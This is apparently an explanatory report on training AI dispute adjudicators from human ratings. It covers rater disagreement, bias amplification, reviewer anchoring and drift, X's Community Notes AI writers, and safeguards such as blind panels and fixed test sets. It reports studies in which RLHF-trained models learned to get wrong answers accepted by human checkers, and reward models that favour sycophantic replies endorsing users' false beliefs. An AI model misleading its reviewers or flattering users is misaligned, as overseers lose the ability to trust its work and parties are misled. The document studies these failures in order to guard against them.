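Keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many examples, which could help by itself. But averaging leaves one label per answer and did almost as well, so the disagreement seems to contain useful information. The bottom row is weaker evidence because requiring full agreement discards most of the data. An AI model also scored the toxicity, though it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. An institution would have to repeat the test on disputes before relying on the results.

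An ordinary reward model produces a single score, so its output doesn't show disagreement even when the developer trains it on every vote. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that such models give similar scores to answers that divide raters and answers that raters agree on. Reward models that predict a spread of scores as well as an average identified the divisive answers. A hybrid adjudicator could use that spread to decide which cases need a person.

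The choice of underlying model may also matter. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared models trained on human feedback with models trained on problems that have checkable answers. The models trained on checkable answers were worse at predicting how opinion would split on the material that divided people most. A developer who picks a model for its mathematics results may therefore get one that is poor at recognising close cases.

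Even a perfect record of the votes doesn't show why reviewers voted as they did. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research showing that disagreement can come from ambiguous questions and differing values as well as from mistakes. In the headphones case, one reviewer may have missed a photograph, another may read "new" more strictly, and a third may think that the seller should lose when the evidence is unclear. More careful reviewing would fix only the missed photograph. A clearer policy would settle what "new" means, and somebody with authority has to decide who should lose when the evidence is unclear.

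### What else the labels contain

This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind it: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the ratings recovers the truth when raters disagree. A reviewer with 90 seconds per file may have no view on whether the wear is worth $20 or $60 but will still click on one, and the training program can't distinguish that click from a considered judgment.

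What a model learns also depends on who rates the answers. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's. An institution that recruits its panel mostly from one side of a market should expect a similar effect.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that training can also amplify a bias. They showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time.

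Inconsistent answers caused the difference. When the researchers added a bias of 3 percentage points to otherwise accurate labels, the network's bias was also 3 points. When they added it to random labels, the network classified every group as sad, because the bias was the only pattern it could learn. Similarly, a panel's slight bias towards buyers would probably do the most damage in disputes where the evidence is thin and the votes are close to random.

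Reviewers can also approve a mistake because the draft explains it well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers to hard reading questions and programming problems. Training on human feedback didn't make the model better at either task, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programs. The researchers could detect this only because they had the correct answers. Arbitrators have more time and training than these participants, and the models tested are now old. Still, an institution without an independent record of which answers were correct would see approvals rise and conclude that its AI had improved.

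Having AI models label the drafts would avoid reviewer fatigue. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one AI judge labelled 2,400 answers and three others relabelled them. The four mostly agreed on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.77) but agreed much less on whether it was faithful to its sources (kappa 0.38). Using the other judges' labels reversed only 1.2 percent of the preference pairs, so the choice of judge made little difference to training. However, four models can agree on a reading of a clause that a human panel would reject.

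### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in human ratings, where raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

Shapira and colleagues examined how this preference gets into reward models. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

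The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. Harder optimisation therefore pushes replies further in whichever direction the reward model already leans.

An AI adjudicator can't please both parties, because they want opposite results, but it can please the arbitrator who reviews its drafts. Suppose the arbitrator in the drywall case reads the AI's analysis and remarks that the site manager's text message seems irrelevant. If arbitrators approve drafts more readily when the drafts echo their remarks, a model trained on those approvals will learn to echo them, including the mistaken ones.

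Ratings from the parties would probably be worse than corrections from a panel. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy increases when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic replies made users trust and prefer the AI more but also made them less willing to repair a conflict. A marketplace that trained its adjudicator on satisfaction scores could therefore have happier users but fewer settlements.

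Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, the developer has to know which beliefs are false, but in a contested dispute that is usually what the adjudicator has to decide.

### When reviewers see the draft first

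When an AI's draft anchors reviewers, some of the model's own decisions are fed back to it as corrections. Suppose a model finds for consumers in 5 percent of cases, while a panel that had never seen its drafts would do so in 20 percent. If reviewers keep the draft's result in 80 percent of cases, whatever they would have decided alone, and use their own judgment in the rest, consumers win in 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 percent of the labels.

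After training on those labels, the model also finds for consumers in 8 percent of cases. The gap shrinks by a fifth, from 15 points to 12, and by another fifth in every later round. Anchoring slows the correction, and at that rate the model needs 13 rounds to come within one point of the panel.

The outcome is different if the reviewers get used to the drafts and their own standard moves, say, a fifth of the way towards the model's in each round.

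| Rounds of training | Model, if reviewers' standard stays at 20% | Model, if reviewers' standard drifts | Reviewers' own standard, if it drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 10.9% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 15.1% | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Eventually | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With drift, the model and the reviewers both end up finding for consumers in 12.5 percent of cases. Of every 1,000 consumers, 125 now win, whereas the original panel would have found for 200. The institution can't detect this shortfall of 75 by comparing the model with today's reviewers, and it can truthfully report that its AI finds for consumers as often as its experts do.

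Quality control can make this worse. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists removing annotators who give too many unexpected answers among the choices developers face. Suppose half the reviewers keep the draft's result in 95 percent of cases and the other half in 65 percent, so the average is still 80 percent. If the developer removes the second group for overruling the AI too often, consumers win in 5.75 percent of the labeled cases instead of 8 percent, and the model hardly changes. Paying reviewers for agreement would have a similar effect.

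These percentages are invented, but experiments have found both anchoring and drift. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among online workers who saw an AI's suggestions while labelling ambiguous material, but does not settle whether experts would resist it better.

Glickman and Sharot measured drift by showing new participants the biased network's answers. Each participant judged a group of faces, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They did so in 33 percent of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs. But the answers they gave before seeing the network's also changed over time. They called 49.9 percent of the groups sad at the start and 61.4 percent in the last block. When other participants saw human answers instead of the network's, their bias did not grow.

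Judging a group of faces in half a second is very different from spending an afternoon on a construction contract, and arbitrators have written rules to guide them. The same research found that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgments, so reviewers whose decisions move towards a model's may be learning from it. An institution can't tell learning from drift by convergence alone.

### X's Community Notes

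Community Notes, on the social network X, is probably the closest large system now in operation. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI systems now write many of the notes, and the ratings help train those systems.

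Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the centre of the algorithm:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generously a user tends to rate. The software infers each user's viewpoint, f_u, from their past ratings, and f_n is the note's appeal to that viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

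Suppose 100 people rate two notes, and 90 of them lean right while ten lean left. All 90 on the right find the first note helpful, and all ten on the left reject it. Nine-tenths of each group find the second note helpful. A simple vote would treat the notes alike, because both have 90 percent approval. The algorithm attributes the split over the first note to viewpoint and gives that note only an average score. It scores the second note highly because both groups find it helpful.

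A marketplace could try the same formula on buyers and sellers, to find decisions that both groups consider fair. It would need another method for the remaining cases, because an adjudicator has to decide every case, including those on which buyers and sellers will never agree. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that about 10 percent of human-written notes with enough ratings end up as helpful and 9 percent as not helpful. The remaining four-fifths stay undecided, and X doesn't show them.

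X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. The largest, the Community Writer, belongs to X's team and uses ratings at nearly every stage. One model predicts which posts could get a helpful note. Another, trained on notes that people found helpful, researches the post and writes a draft. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. After the writer submits a note, another model checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three.

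In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that were rated helpful, while using only 22 percent of the ratings. The daily number of helpful notes on X, from people and AI together, rose 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived. AI hasn't replaced human writers, since 30 percent of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

These figures are impressive, but they measure helpful ratings, which the team trained the system to obtain. Before the launch, Li and colleagues warned that models trained this way could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 percent of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes.

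Li and Bakker (2026), who had both worked with X's team on the 2025 proposal, tested their own AI writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Over three months it wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Thirteen percent of the AI notes received "helpful" status, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. But on posts that had both kinds, the human notes were usually written first and collected more than twice as many ratings, which the algorithm rewards.

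When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings instead, the AI notes did better overall, but their advantage varied with the raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.10 among neutral raters and nearly as much among those on the left, but only about 0.01 among those on the right. AI notes also had slightly higher helpfulness scores among people who had rated every note on a post.

X has also tried a process much closer to an arbitrator's edits. Since February 2026, an AI has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them in response to written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to early May. Another AI model judged whether each revision had taken up a suggestion. The revisions took up 38 percent of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1 percent of those that expressed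 a value judgment.

The final versions scored higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, but only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 percent of notes by people alone. Even if the 1.8 percent figure counts every version separately, at most about 3 percent of the posts with collaborative notes ended up with a helpful one. Those posts may have been harder, since three-quarters of them had attracted no other note.

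A shortage of raters also held these notes back. Half of the notes had five raters or fewer, and only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Since later versions were rated by a largely different panel, some of the apparent improvement may come from the change of raters. An institution that compares this year's approval rate with last year's has the same problem if its arbitrators have changed.

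### Who controls the ratings?

Critics of Community Notes mostly worry about the raters. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20 percent of raters supply 80 percent of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most politically polarised. When they reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes previously classed as helpful lost that status.

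That is 3 percent of the notes, which is a lot of influence for ten people. Removing the busiest 10,000 raters changed far more. Nudo and colleagues describe this group as roughly 0.007 percent of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8 percent. They also assume in their simulation that the remaining raters would not have rated more once the busiest ones had gone.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes in each run. Nudo and colleagues report that even a small minority of bad actors could suppress reliable notes. The algorithm requires agreement between opposing sides, which makes it hard for one side to push a note through but also gives each side something like a veto.

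The ratings also favour easy subjects. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that when a claim was harder to check, raters complained more often that the note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect or badly sourced. A note-writing model trained on these ratings could improve its record by avoiding difficult claims.

The way the Community Writer already selects posts could leave a gap in later training data. In the largest pool of candidates, its filter dropped about a quarter of the posts on which people wrote notes that were later rated helpful. If nobody writes a note on a post that the filter rejects, the post enters the training data as one that never produced a helpful note, which seems to confirm the filter's prediction. Settlements and unequal appeals leave similar gaps in an adjudicator's training data, but the model's own selection causes this one.

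### Safeguards and their costs

The surest way to keep a model's drafts from influencing its training labels is to have some panels decide cases without seeing a draft. It is cheaper to have every reviewer write down a view before seeing the draft, and this gives a cleaner label than an edited draft does. But Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and their answers still drifted toward the AI's. An institution therefore needs some reviewers who don't work with the AI at all, and has to pay them for full decisions.

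Suppose a platform sends 1,000 of its 10,000 cases, chosen at random, to reviewers who haven't seen the model's decision, and they find for consumers in 20 percent. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to show that a model finding for consumers in only 5 percent of cases does so too rarely. But if the developer mixes these labels with the 9,000 from reviewers who saw the model's decision first, the share of consumer wins in the training data rises only from 8 to 9.2 percent. To correct the model, the developer would have to train on the independent decisions alone or give them far more weight, and either choice means the model effectively learns from fewer examples.

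Storing vote shares costs almost nothing where a panel already exists, and the results from Ali and colleagues support doing so, at least for toxicity. A single arbitrator produces no vote share, and adding two more would roughly triple the cost of review. Asking the arbitrator how confident they are is a cheaper substitute. In the same experiments, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22 percent more than training on yes-or-no ratings.

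The evidence for collecting reasons is more mixed. Reasons let a developer tell a missed photograph from a disagreement about policy. But De and colleagues found that suggestions with checkable evidence improved notes no more than other suggestions did, and they suspect that being expected to write comments put some raters off. An institution could ask for a sentence or two only when a reviewer changes the result or the panel is split.

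Choosing training cases at random prevents the parties, the busiest reviewers or the model itself from determining what the model learns, but experts then spend much of their time on easy cases. A developer can reduce this by giving close cases a 50 percent chance of selection and the rest 5 percent, then counting each selected close case twice and every other selected case 20 times. Because every case had a known chance of selection, these weights restore the true proportions even if the model is poor at recognising close cases. Random selection still leaves out disputes that settle before a decision.

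A fixed test set would reveal the drift to 12.5 percent. Suppose outsiders decided 500 files before training began and found for consumers in 100 of them. The drifted model would find for consumers in only 62 or 63. The institution should give some of the same files to its reviewers every year, because their standard can change too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels change over time.

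Outsiders cost money. They may also have their own biases, so a fixed test measures change better than correctness. The test also becomes outdated when the law or the marketplace's policy changes, so the institution can add new files each year while keeping most of the old ones. The developer must never train on any of these files, and shouldn't see the results so often that each new version is fitted to the test.

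Freezing a version gives everyone time to measure it. X's team stopped all changes to the Community Writer's code, models and post feeds from 2 to 29 June 2026, so that its figures would all come from a single system. This meant four weeks without improvements. An adjudicator handles far fewer cases than X handles notes, so it might need a freeze of many months to collect enough decisions, and any fault would affect parties throughout that time. The institution would need an exception for urgent repairs, with a new version number for each one.

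Freezing the model also doesn't stop reviewers from drifting towards it. In the earlier example, a model frozen at 5 percent would stay there while pulling the reviewers' own standard from 20 percent to 17, then 14.6, then 12.7. The longer an institution keeps one version in use, the more it needs some reviewers who have never seen that version's drafts.
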